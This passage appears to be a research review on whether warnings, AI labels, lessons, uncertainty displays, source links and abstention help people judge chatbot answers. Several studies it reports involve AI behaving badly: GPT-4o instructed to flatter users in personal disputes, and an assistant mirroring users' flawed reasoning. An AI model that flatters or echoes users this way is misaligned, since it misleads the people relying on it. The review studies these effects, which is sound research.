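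The source of a label may also matter, though the evidence is mixed. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes an experiment by Yaqub and colleagues (2020) in which labels from fact-checkers discouraged sharing more than labels from news media, the public or AI. A chatbot's error warning comes from the company that made the chatbot. People might believe it more because it is an admission against the company's interest, or less if they take it for legal boilerplate.

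Warning labels on some false posts can also affect the unlabelled ones, because readers may assume that fact-checkers examined those and found nothing wrong. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) call this the implied truth effect, and Science News Explores' *Warnings may help flag fake news, but they also backfire* reported on an early version of their research. In one experiment, people who saw no labels were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. Those who saw labels on some false headlines were willing to share 16.1% of the labelled ones but 36.2% of the unlabelled ones. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked true headlines as true, because unmarked headlines no longer looked verified.

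On these figures, labels reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if they cover at least about a third of them. If one in ten were labelled, people would share about 34% of the false headlines, more than with no labels. That estimate is probably too high, because readers who rarely see a label have less reason to assume that every headline has been checked.

A permanent banner cannot cause this effect within a chatbot, because it appears under every answer. A selective warning, such as DeepSeek's extra message on answers about medicine or law, might cause it. Users who get used to that message could assume that an answer about history or cooking is safe because it lacks the message.

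People may also forget a label sooner than the claim it labeled. Skurnik and colleagues (2005) showed 146 people health claims, some of which were labeled false. Green and Armstrong report that people later remembered some of the false claims as true, that repeating the correction made this worse after three days, and that older adults were more prone to this error. A warning helps most with decisions that people make while they can still see it.

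### Which of these conditions does a chatbot banner meet?

Warnings in other fields had the clearest effects under a handful of conditions. A permanent banner of the kind Italy's competition authority accepted meets few of them.

| Condition | Example from another field | Permanent chatbot banner |
|---|---|---|
| People can hardly miss it | Pictures on half of a cigarette pack | Partly: always on the screen, but usually small and plain |
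| It arrives when people can still act | Text alerts about overdrafts | Partly: visible during the decision, but also at all other times |
| It names a specific danger or claim | Heart attack caution on a supplement; fact-check label | No |
| It changes, so people keep noticing it | Rotating health warnings; security warnings with a varying appearance | No |
| It makes clear what to do | Move money into the account; do not share the post | Partly: it says to check, but not where or how |
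| The company can remove it by improving the product | Proposition 65 | No |

A provider could improve some of this without new technology by making the banner larger, varying its wording and linking it to a suitable source, such as the tax authority's website for a question about tax. It could also name the danger specific to a subject, such as by warning under a medical answer that the chatbot sometimes gets doses wrong. Such a warning would be more like the caution about heart attacks than the supplement disclaimer.

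A general error warning would still help users less than a fact-check label, which names a particular false claim, because the warning leaves users to find the false claim themselves. Fact-checkers can label a post because thousands of people read the same text, so one check serves all of them. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and usually nobody has checked it by the time that user reads it.

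## Do warnings and AI labels change what people believe and do?

Researchers have tested messages about AI in the same kind of randomised experiments used for cigarette and supplement labels. Some messages lowered people's opinion of an AI system but hardly changed how they used its advice. Others changed people's beliefs considerably, though not always for the better.

### Three banners above a flattering chatbot

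*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 2,610 people who had been in a real dispute, for example because they had excluded someone or interfered in another person's business. Each participant discussed the dispute with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. The chat ended after the participant's eighth message.

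One group saw no banner. Each of the other three groups saw one of these above the chat the whole time:

- a plain AI notice, "This chatbot is AI, not human"
- a sycophancy warning, which added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning with a further sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how right they thought they had been. They also said whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. The table gives the effects compared with no banner, as Cohen's d, with 95% confidence intervals (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) in brackets.

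| Outcome | Plain AI notice | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No clear effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
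| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The plain notice, worded much like the European Commission's suggestion for Article 50 of the AI Act, had no detectable effect on any measure. But the participants probably already knew they were using a chatbot, so the notice gave them no new information. An AI notice can matter more when people don't already know that AI is involved. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they learned a reply came from AI.

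The two specific warnings made people slightly more critical of the chatbot and less keen to return to it, but did not reliably make them less sure they had been in the right or more willing to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give a false sense of protection.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than their data support. Before the experiment, they set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about and decided to treat a benefit as ruled out only if the confidence interval stayed below that value. For the specific warnings, three of the four intervals on the last two outcomes extend above it. The data rule out a large benefit, but either warning could have reduced people's belief that they were in the right by up to about 0.2, which would be a small but real benefit.

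It is also unclear how much participants should have changed their minds, because some may have been in the right and the experiment had no independent judgement of each dispute. The experiment therefore could not measure appropriate reliance. It measured intentions right after the chat, so it does not show who went on to apologise.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may trust a chatbot less and still be swayed by it because flattery works through feelings, and none of the banners made participants feel less understood, validated or cared for. Another possible explanation is that people readily accept that flattery influences others but doubt that it influences them. Chan and Sengupta (2010) found that flattery affects people even when they recognise it as insincere.

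Ibrahim and colleagues also cite an experiment on political discussions by Marvel and Ju (2026), in which warning labels did not reduce sycophantic AI's tendency to make people overconfident. Neither result settles whether error warnings work, because people may find it easier to doubt a claim about the world than a flattering view of themselves.

### Warnings before political conversations

Warnings have had much larger effects when an AI system tries to change people's political opinions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) combines several experiments, in which short warnings reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 48.1% on average. The confidence interval runs from about 37% to 60%, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

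The general warnings alone produced a 45.9% reduction. In one of the experiments, with 1,216 people, a general and a specific warning reduced attitude change by almost the same amount, although the evidence for the general warning was borderline on its own. This is encouraging for general warnings, given that a general disclaimer on dietary supplements had little effect where a specific caution worked.

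The difference from the sycophancy experiment may arise because people who are warned that an AI might mislead them about politics can simply keep the opinion they already had, while people who are warned that an AI might be flattering them have to give up a comfortable one. No experiment has compared the two situations directly, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Resisting an AI's persuasion is useful only if the AI is wrong. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested an AI that was mostly right. They recruited 2,144 Americans who believed something that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. Each participant then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was told to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

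Before the conversation, one group read nothing about bias. Another read that ChatGPT has biases, that they lean in no particular political direction, and that AI companies try to correct them. The third and fourth groups read that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party, with one group getting a milder warning and the other a stronger one. The stronger warning included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other side.

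Without a warning, participants' agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The stronger warning reduced that drop by 28%, to 0.86 points, and the milder warning reduced it by 23%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1% with the stronger warning. Both partisan warnings also reduced persuasion compared with the message about undirected bias, which suggests that people cared mainly about whose side the AI seemed to be on.

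If the economists are right, the warning caused underreliance, because people kept false beliefs that a truthful conversation would otherwise have corrected. Those who read the stronger warning wrote and argued more, so they hadn't simply stopped listening.

The stronger warning changed participants' beliefs substantially but lowered their general trust in AI chatbots only slightly (d = 0.10). In the sycophancy experiment, trust in the chatbot fell slightly more, with no reliable change in what people believed about their conflict. The two experiments measured trust differently, but they suggest that a fall in trust does not show whether people have become better or worse at using AI advice.

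### Error warnings on factual, medical and reasoning questions

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best result for a general error warning. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, answer general questions correctly and then write two false versions of each answer, one with subtle fabrications and one with obvious ones. In one answer, the subtle version changed white to pale violet, and the obvious version changed it to neon green.

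Each of the 419 participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Six answers were true, and the other twelve were split equally between two kinds of false answer. About half the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The warning lowered their ratings of both kinds of false answer but not of true ones. It therefore helped them tell true answers from false ones, rather than making them more suspicious of every answer.

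The improvement was modest, however. Nahar and colleagues counted a false answer as recognised if a participant rated it 1 or 2. The warning raised this share from 25% to 32% for subtle fabrications and from 48% to 57% for obvious ones. Someone who picked ratings at random would have recognised 40%.

The warning also did not stop people from liking or sharing false answers. Two features of the experiment made the warning more likely to work. The researchers asked participants to judge accuracy, which people rarely do unprompted while trying to get something done. The session also took only about 15 minutes, so nobody had time to get used to the message.

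*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured whether people followed advice from GPT-4o. Its 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that they could compare responses to good and bad advice. One group's advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information".

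On the logic questions, the disclaimer had the effect lawmakers presumably want. The share of wrong advice that people followed fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of right advice they followed rose from 66% to 71%. The researchers measure appropriate reliance by dividing the share of right advice followed by the share of wrong advice followed, and this ratio improved from 1.17 to 1.62. Participants who saw the disclaimer also gained less confidence from following wrong advice than from following right advice, which was not true of the group without a disclaimer.

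The increase in how often people followed correct advice could easily be due to chance. The improvement in appropriate reliance was only just statistically significant, but Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons between their three interventions and ordinary advice, and about two would be expected to reach significance by chance even if none of the interventions worked. The share of correct final answers did not differ significantly. LSAT questions also test reasoning, not knowledge of the law, so the result may not carry over to someone asking a chatbot about an eviction notice.

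In the jar task, the disclaimer did not significantly improve appropriate reliance. The table shows the results of both experiments and of a medical experiment reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026).

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | Average rating of true answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
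| | Average rating of subtly false answers | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| | Average rating of obviously false answers | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Bo and colleagues, logic | Right advice followed | 66% | 71% |
| | Wrong advice followed | 56% | 44% |
| Bo and colleagues, jars | Helpful advice followed more than halfway | 80% | 74% |
| | Unhelpful advice followed more than halfway | 61% | 53% |
| Kıyak and colleagues | Diagnosis changed after ChatGPT disagreed | 15.3% | 15.9% |

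The jar results show why the proportion of good advice matters. Participants who saw the disclaimer followed less of both the helpful and the unhelpful advice, though either difference could be due to chance. If the averages were exact and half of 100 suggestions were unhelpful, the disclaimer would stop people from following four unhelpful suggestions and three helpful ones. If only 20 were unhelpful, it would stop them from following fewer than two unhelpful suggestions and about five helpful ones. As a chatbot becomes more accurate, it matters more that a warning doesn't reduce trust in correct answers. The warning didn't reduce that trust in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, where two-thirds of the answers were false.

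Kıyak and colleagues gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Half of the students saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. The warning made almost no difference to how often students changed their diagnosis.

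The paper's title overstates the result. The students rarely followed ChatGPT even without the warning, so, as the researchers point out, the warning could not have reduced their reliance much. The estimate is also imprecise, since the warning could have halved the odds that a student changed their diagnosis or more than doubled them. The researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so neither diagnosis was clearly right and the experiment cannot show whether students became better at judging advice. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who did not see it. That difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, it would suggest more careful thinking.

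In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. In one experiment they describe, Spearing and colleagues found that measures focusing on the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

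The review's conclusion is reasonable but rests on few studies. Of the 18 it classifies, only three tested a general warning or disclaimer, and the favourable experiment by Nahar and colleagues is not among them. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and by their classification all three studies measured reliance and none measured checking. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so those who read "verify this information" could only reconsider the answer themselves.

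Experiments that keep people from looking things up can't show whether a real warning would lead them to check a reliable source or only make them guess. This is a serious gap, because the warnings that Italy's competition authority accepted mostly tell users to check the answers.

### What labels do to true, false and unlabelled content

Altay and Gilardi (*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, 2024) tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The label "AI-generated" made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false and whether AI or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false.

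So the label reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Participants were sceptical because they assumed that AI had written the headline with no human supervision, not because they took "AI-generated" to mean "false". This assumption would often be correct in the EU, because its labelling rule has an exception for human-reviewed text.

A label can also have no effect on belief. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages changed people's support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly affect this change,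 how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

Almost 95% of the people who saw one of these labels believed it, but the labels did not make the arguments less persuasive. The experiment therefore separates understanding a label from acting on it more clearly than most. Whether the labels failed depends on their purpose. If people judged the arguments on their merits, learning who had made them was no reason to change their minds. But the result is discouraging for lawmakers who expect labels to protect voters from AI persuasion. The warnings that did reduce persuasion gave people a reason to distrust the AI, while these labels only stated where the arguments came from.

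Labels should be more useful on pictures than on text, because the origin of a picture matters more. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Labels made both false and true claims less credible when an AI-generated image accompanied them. A true report of a flood would therefore lose some credibility if it used a labeled AI illustration.

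Labels on AI-generated images also made false claims more credible when the claims came with unlabeled, human-made images. This resembles the implied truth effect of fact-check labels. The problem could be worse on real social networks, where many AI-generated images are also unlabeled.

### How often AI answers come with a disclaimer

People can only respond to warnings they see, and AI models have largely stopped including disclaimers in their answers to medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

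| Release year of the models | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is uncertain, but the later decline is clear. Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for medical images such as X-rays and mammograms, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added a disclaimer to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the kind of image, and a simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

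Even the older models did not include disclaimers where they were most needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can cause poisoning.

More recent data show large differences between models and no steady decline. For *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. About 11% contained a statement that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91% of its answers, while 21 models did so in fewer than 2%. Newer models were not consistently better or worse than older ones, which suggests the rate depends on each company's choices for each model.

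Both teams sent their questions through the companies' programming interfaces, which return only the model's answer, so neither study measured everything that users see. The ChatGPT app also displays a standing notice that it can make mistakes. People using the app therefore still see warnings, but now mostly in a fixed part of the screen, where they can more easily get used to them, rather than in the answers.

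Models still often refer people to a professional, which Sharma and colleagues did not count as a disclaimer. In the data from Flathers and colleagues, an AI model classified 85% of answers as giving this advice. Human reviewers were somewhat stricter and found it in 74% of a sample. By the AI model's count, the rate was 95% when the person asking seemed to be a patient or relative and 66% when they seemed to be a clinician. This advice has an advantage over a general error warning because it gives people something definite to do.

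Many answers also contained cautions about particular treatments. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, for anxiety, all but two included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that the drug should not be the first choice. These cautions concern the risks of the drug, not the chance that the chatbot has misunderstood the patient's condition and suggested the wrong treatment.

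## What helps people judge AI answers better than a fixed warning?

A fixed warning is the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so researchers have also tried teaching people about AI, showing how uncertain each answer is, adding links to sources, slowing users down and changing the model. A good measure would reduce overreliance without increasing underreliance, and take little enough time that people will tolerate it.

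### A short lesson that made students reject right answers

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a brief lesson with 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. Nineteen read a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of hallucinations. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. The lesson took about three and a half minutes longer to read.

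All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four recommendations were right, and four were wrong but looked convincing. Students who rejected a recommendation chose from other possible answers.

People who had read the lesson accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right recommendations, compared with 19% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. At these average rates, the lesson would improve results only if more than about 70% of ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong, even if everyone who rejected a wrong one then found the right answer.

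Students who read the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. But knowing that a language model predicts words does not help anyone find the mistake in a particular calculation. The experiment also had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate benefit. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson, but if a provider published such a text, its users would include people who skip it.

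Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite Chiang and Yin (2021), who reduced overreliance by telling people that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar data. They also cite Morrill and Noetel (2023), whose five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Chiang and Yin's message may have worked because it told people when to be careful.

### Longer courses and more specific lessons

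*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports a study of 116 middle-school pupils, some of whom attended a two-hour workshop before they all solved science problems with a language model. Pupils who attended were less likely than the others to accept vague prompts, and they asked more follow-up questions when a prompt was likely to produce a poor answer. Their judgements of the model's answers also depended more on how well the prompt described the problem. However, they were not clearly better at telling good prompts from vague ones, so they may partly have become stricter about all prompts.

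That workshop changed what pupils did, but many studies measure only what people say about themselves. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model being trained. They reported higher AI literacy than a control group, averaging 55.2 compared with 51.4. These scores do not show whether participants would notice a wrong answer.

In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested an animation and a set of images on Australian adults without a university education. Both made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT risky health questions but had no effect on their willingness to ask low-risk ones. The Estonian lesson did not produce this selective caution. However, the Australian trial measured intentions rather than behaviour.

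A lesson can also cover one model's weaknesses. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught 20 people what GPT-3.5 Turbo was good and bad at. Before and after the lesson, participants said whether they would use the model for each of the same 20 multiple-choice questions. Eighteen became better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (d = 0.88).

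The study had no control group, and the participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. They also got worse at predicting failures on some subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied the descriptions to questions that didn't match them.

Mozannar and colleagues had earlier used the same descriptions and found that people's final answers did not improve. Stringham and colleagues explain that someone may correctly expect the model to fail and still be unable to answer the question alone. Outside an experiment, that person could ask a pharmacist or a lawyer, so being able to predict failures is still useful.

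Better models leave fewer error patterns to teach users. Among a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five types that GPT-3.5 Turbo got wrong at least a third of the time, which together accounted for 38% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one such type, which accounted for 11% of its errors. A user who remembered that type would still be unprepared for the other 89%, and would have to learn something new when the provider replaced the model.

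### Are people who know more about AI overconfident?

People who know more about AI may also overrate their own judgement. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports on a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which ChatGPT users generally overestimated their performance, and those with higher AI literacy overestimated it more.

*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) found something similar for AI-generated video. People who reported higher AI literacy judged the videos better, but they were also more likely to overestimate their results, rank themselves too highly against others and be too sure of their judgements.

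Neither result shows that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident. In the video study, participants rated their own literacy, and someone who overrates their knowledge will probably overrate their performance too. Good judgement with too much confidence may still be better than poor judgement, and the overconfidence matters most if it stops people from checking.

It can also cause underreliance. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of ChatGPT use on quiz problems, students ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts, more often than they followed a wrong suggestion. Lessons that focus on hallucinations may make underreliance more common.

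### The gap between a model's confidence and its readers'

Unlike a lesson, which gives people general knowledge in advance, an uncertainty display gives them information about the specific answer they are reading. Language models calculate probabilities as they write, and researchers can turn these into a confidence score for each answer. Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right.

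To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers, to get the expected calibration error. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. The gaps are 15 and 0 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points.

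As well as being calibrated, a confidence score has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right and labels every one "80% confident", it is perfectly calibrated but no more helpful than a fixed warning. Researchers test for this difference by repeatedly picking one right and one wrong answer at random and counting how often the right one has the higher score. Scores no better than chance give 50%, and perfect scores give 100%.

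In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 122 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence scores identified the right one 75% to 78% of the time. The participants' estimates did so only 59% to 60% of the time, because the wording of the explanations conveyed little of the information in the scores. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

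In a second experiment, with 179 people, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Long explanations made people more confident than short ones but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal score, people's estimates were better calibrated and people told right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

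Yet the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants did not know enough to improve on the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A good uncertainty display can help people recognize when to look something up, but it helps their decisions much less if they have no source to consult.

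### "I'm not sure, but…"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 participants answered eight difficult medical questions and could search the internet. Most of them also saw answers from an AI system that was right half the time. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

Participants who saw these phrases answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the same AI answers without them. They also agreed with the AI less often, 75% of the time instead of 81%. Since accuracy rose while agreement fell, overreliance must have fallen by more than any rise in underreliance. Both groups spent about 2.1 minutes per question. Impersonal phrases such as "There is uncertainty, but" had weaker effects, which could be due to chance.

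The researchers chose at random which answers would begin with a phrase expressing doubt, so the phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong. The phrases probably helped by making people check. Participants said they searched the internet for 34% of the answers with a first-person phrase and 23% of the others. Phrases that reflected the model's real uncertainty might have led people to check the answers that most needed it.

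The first-person phrases recovered only part of the accuracy people lost by using the AI, since people without it were right 74% of the time. The phrases also made people less willing to use the system, which gives a company competing for users a reason to leave them out. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty. Researchers are trying to train models to convey it better, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026).

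People may not know what a confidence number means, even though it looks more precise than a phrase. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to. Someone who reads the label that way will check less, even if the number is perfectly calibrated.

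The same team showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Those who saw some indication of confidence rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 on average, and that of low-confidence answers 3.62. The indications did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, even though one wrong answer gave a starting dose for a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. The experiment measured opinions of a single answer, so it does not show whether the labels would have led anyone to check the dose.

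### Source links and highlighted passages

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links to sources. Its 308 participants answered difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with help from an AI system that was right half the time. Some of the system's answers had three links, and some had a paragraph of explanation.

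*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. The 192 participants answered medical questions with a model that was right half the time, and could open links or search the web. One display gave a single score for the whole answer, another gave a score for each step in a diagram of the reasoning, and the third highlighted individual words in red, with darker red for more uncertain words.

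| Measure | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lesson (Puppart and Aru) | 56% → 49% | 19% → 37% | 3.4 minutes of reading; no clear change per puzzle |
| Links added to a bare answer (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 68% | 33% → 27% | 11 to 30 seconds more per question |
| Links added to an answer with an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 83% → 77% | 22% → 20% | 13 to 23 seconds more per question |
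| One score for the whole answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 52% → 55% | 17% → 23% | No clear change |
| A score for each reasoning step (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 52% → 52% | 17% → 18% | No clear change |
| Highlighted words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 52% → 57% | 17% → 11% | No clear change |

Source links are the only measure in the table that reduced both kinds of error. They helped only slightly when answers included an explanation, as chatbot answers usually do, and people still accepted 77% of the wrong ones. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%).

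Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. Those who clicked also took about twice as long, and they may have been more careful to begin with.

Some participants treated the mere presence of links as a sign of quality, and 29 said they had rejected answers without any. Relying on links this way helps only if the links are good. Kim and colleagues used real, mostly accurate sources, and they warn that fake or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

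Surprisingly, highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often overall. They may have assumed that the words without highlighting were reliable, much as readers of fact-checked news tend to trust posts without a label. A word can also score as uncertain when the fact is not in doubt, for example because the model gives similar probabilities to "large" and "big". Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting did reduce overreliance, but also led people to reject more right answers.

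The diagram of reasoning steps had a different drawback, which was that people checked the AI's answers less. The estimated share of answers for which they opened a link fell from 56% to 32%, and they searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. But neither the diagram nor the other two displays made people's own answers more accurate, perhaps because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

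### Making people think before they accept an answer

A provider can also add a step that interrupts the user. In 2021, before chatbots became common, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested such steps in an experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

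Extra time alone may not improve judgement. In the Estonian experiment, students who spent longer on recommendations rejected more of them, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Puppart and Aru did not control how long anyone took, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that a simple delay could increase underreliance.

Urging people to be suspicious doesn't seem to help either. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes experiments in which people classified geometric shapes with advice that gradually got worse. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it.

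Carelessness is only part of the problem. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports on a study that used a model chosen because it usually got the questions wrong. Paying people for accuracy raised their share of right answers from 9% to 16%, but people without AI got 27% right.

Deciding first can backfire if users tell the chatbot their decision. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival and then discussed the task with an AI assistant. People with worse initial rankings got worse advice, because the assistant tended to reflect their reasoning rather than correct it. Training in prompt writing reduced this tendency, but mistakes in users' rankings still carried over into the advice. An interface that asks for the user's answer first should therefore keep that answer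 from the model.

A more ambitious design would have the AI ask questions instead of giving answers. MIT Media Lab argues that systems that structure people's reasoning may suit learning better than "authoritative answer machines". That makes sense for homework, but someone asking for a tax appeal deadline mostly wants the date.

### Changing the model instead of the user

Changes to the model, such as having it decline to answer when it is unsure, can protect people who ignore every label and link. OpenAI's 2025 article *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compared two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5 Thinking Mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. It gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini and nearly as many right ones.

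OpenAI blamed part of the problem on how the industry scores models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise the score but never lower it. A test could instead deduct nine points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* would then average *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points per answer, which is above zero only if *p* is above 90%. Training with such scores would teach a model to answer only when it was at least 90% confident, provided its confidence was well calibrated.

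When a model declines to answer, users who cannot find the answer elsewhere are left without one. In the Artificial Analysis benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon (68 in 100 against 59) but also more wrong ones (22 against 5). Suppose users accept every full answer and work out the rest themselves. If they get more than about 35% of the rest right, they will end up with more right answers using Gemini. If they use a reliable source and get 90% of the rest right, they will end up with about 91 right answers in 100 using Gemini and 77 using Claude.

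This calculation treats a wrong answer as no worse than a missing one. A wrong answer about a medicine dose is much worse than none, so the case for declining is stronger there. Users would probably prefer a guess when they ask for film suggestions.

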